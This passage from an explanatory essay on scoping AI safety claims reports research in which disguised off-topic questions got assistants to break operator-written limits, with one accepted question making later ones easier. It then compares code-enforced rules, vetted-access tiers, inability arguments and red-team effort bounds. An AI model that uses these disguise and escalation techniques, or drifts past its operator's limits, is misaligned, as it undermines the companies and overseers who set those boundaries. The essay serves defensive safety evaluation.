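The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, they show that companies that wrote identical instructions would have got very different protection depending on the model they chose. Llama-3.3 accepted disguised off-topic questions about 96% of the time. How often a model refused plain off-topic questions was a poor guide to how often it refused disguised ones. Qwen-3 refused plain off-topic questions more often than Claude Opus 4.1 did, but it accepted most of the disguised ones.

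Getting a model to accept one disguised question also made it easier to get others accepted. In an experiment with a human resources assistant, the researchers first sent a disguised question that the model was likely to accept and then tried others. The refusal rate of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model on disguised questions fell from 93% to 29%.

The results don't show that these assistants were dangerous. The exam questions were harmless, and a bank's chatbot that solves an algebra problem costs the bank little. The model's general safeguards, which the test did not examine, would also have applied to a request for help making a weapon. Lei and colleagues consider an assistant to have lost control of its limits if it answers a forbidden but harmless question. That is fair for the limits the company wrote, but not for every safeguard in the model.

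The test is still somewhat lenient for a robustness claim, because a determined user would adapt each question to the model's refusals, and the researchers did not do this when they rewrote the questions. They call a good score necessary but not sufficient. They also describe another rewrite that got coding help from two leading models acting as assistants for a different purpose.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each question, which told the model to go back to its instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. A company would have to test the reminder on its own model before relying on it.

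A filter that accepts only questions similar to past ones would set a boundary much like an ODD derived from recorded data, but disguising an off-topic question works against this filter for the same reason that it works against the model. In Lei and colleagues' plot for the medical scheduler, the disguised questions lay closer on average to the legitimate ones than the plain off-topic questions did.

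### Four substitutes

A written purpose is a weak boundary, so a developer may do better to limit its claim in another way. The table gives four options, each with an invented example.

| What the developer limits | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| What the product can do | "The booking assistant cannot cancel another passenger's ticket." |
| Who can use it | "Only 5,000 people whose identity and employer we have checked can use the model without its cyber filter." |
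| The kind of harm | "The model gives a trained chemist no useful help with nerve agents beyond what the internet offers." |
| The attacker's effort | "Three specialists failed to get usable help with a cyberattack in 600 hours." |

### Narrow products with enforced limits

A company can put the limit in ordinary program code instead of instructing the model to follow it. Before the booking assistant cancels a ticket, the program checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who has logged in. If it doesn't, the program blocks the cancellation, even if the customer has persuaded the model to attempt it. This comes closest to the speed cap in Regulation 157, because the limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

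Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many rules a program can enforce like this. They used rules for customer service assistants (including an airline's), an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74%), and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks. The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57. A language model had written the medical rules, so they may differ from what a hospital would require.

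The assistants broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules appeared only in the model's instructions. Checks in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the assistants completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an action gives the model information about what went wrong, so that it can try something permissible.

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the program, and only as far as the checks are correct. It doesn't cover most of what the assistant writes. Code can't reliably stop the assistant from inventing a baggage rule or wrongly deciding that a customer has asked for compensation. A customer can also try to get weapons advice from the booking assistant, unless the company restricts replies to fixed templates. Someone who wants such advice can also go to another product built on the same model.

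This approach also works poorly for general-purpose agents, because their designers can't list the permitted actions in advance. Of the 80 agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 55 concerned general-purpose agents, and none gave the agent a set of checkable rules that applied across tasks. Even among the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents, only five did. Many companies may therefore be relying on the model's judgement for limits that a few lines of code could enforce.

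### Access for verified users

A developer can offer a model's riskier abilities only to people it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June 2026. In September, according to Axios, OpenAI said it would restrict the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Restricted access lets security professionals do work that a filter for the general public would block.

A tier reduces the number of potential attackers. Suppose one user in 100,000 is hostile. A product with 100 million users would have about 1,000 hostile users, while the expected number in a tier of 5,000 would be 0.05. The real figure for the tier would probably be higher, because its extra abilities give attackers a reason to apply under a false name, bribe a member or steal a password. The checks must also cover something the developer can verify, and Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality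 in June.

The claim does not cover how well the public version resists attack. If that version has the same abilities behind stronger filters, a jailbreak may give an outsider much of what verified users get. Verification also doesn't make an approved user's own system secure. A testing company with legitimate access could lose control of its account or connect the model to an agent that reads a stranger's hidden instructions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, access tiers no longer apply.

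### Limits by kind of harm

A claim can also be limited to one kind of harm, across all products and users. Buhl and colleagues outline a safety case of this type, based on the claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They call this an inability argument and divide it by field, with a level of ability in each that the model must not reach.

A true inability argument holds up well against jailbreaks because they can't extract knowledge that a model lacks. It also doesn't depend on how people phrase their requests, so it avoids the difficulty that OffTopicEval exposed.

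A developer can't practically support such a claim by waiting to see whether harm occurs. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the risk is lower would take 30 million years of representative use without such an event. The developer therefore has to rely on tests of the model's abilities and on expert judgement about how much ability a catastrophe would require.

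A model's abilities can also grow after testing, as people find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it further. The illustration therefore adds a margin for a year of expected improvement and requires a new safety case once the margin is used up. The argument also doesn't cover harms that nobody listed, or plans that combine modest help from several fields. It is becoming harder to make for the most capable models, as Anthropic's own warning about the biology and cyber abilities of Fable 5 suggests. A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability has to show that its safeguards work.

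### Claims limited by attacker effort

For safeguards, the most direct claim states how much work they withstood. The Code of Practice already requires developers to have many safeguards attacked, and the results can be put in terms of hours. A safety case would turn such a result into an argument with four parts, which Buhl and colleagues call scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For a chatbot's protection against helping with cyberattacks, it might read as follows:

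- **Scope:** this version of the model, in the public chat product, with an ordinary paid account, for the next six months or until someone publishes a stronger method of attack.
- **Objective:** a team of three specialists should need more than 200 hours to get usable help with an attack on a power grid.
- **Argument:** anyone able to spend that much skilled work could do about as well without the chatbot.
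- **Evidence:** a test in which such a team failed for 600 hours, and a comparison with a team that had only the internet.

The scope here serves as an operational design domain (ODD), but it describes access, time and the current state of attack techniques instead of roads and weather. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until the argument convinces a reviewer. The reviewer could challenge any of the four parts, but the argument looks especially weak in this example because the three specialists might share their jailbreak with people who could not have managed the attack alone.

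If testers attack a system for 600 hours without success, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim that attacks succeed less than once per 200 hours, but only for attackers like the testers. A later attacker may be more skilled, use a better automated search, or have read a paper published after the test.

Together, members of the public can also spend far more hours on attacks than the testers did, and only one person has to succeed and post the result. The developer can partly address this by watching for published jailbreaks and ending the claim when one appears, as in the example's scope.

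There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce harm, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite critics who think safety cases create false confidence because good ones are so hard to write and review. Most people who work with safety cases consider them effective, but they have also invested in the method. An effort-limited claim is easier to check than most parts of a safety case because another team can repeat the attack.

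A carmaker could make the same kind of claim alongside its ODD. It might state that, on motorways and below 130 km/h, the car fails less than once per 10,000 hours of ordinary driving, and that two specialists with a printer and a rented car tried for 200 hours to make it misread a sign without succeeding. The carmaker would have to keep the two figures separate, because 30,000 hours of motorway driving without a failure add no evidence that the car resists attack, and a car that resists altered signs may still brake too late in the rain.
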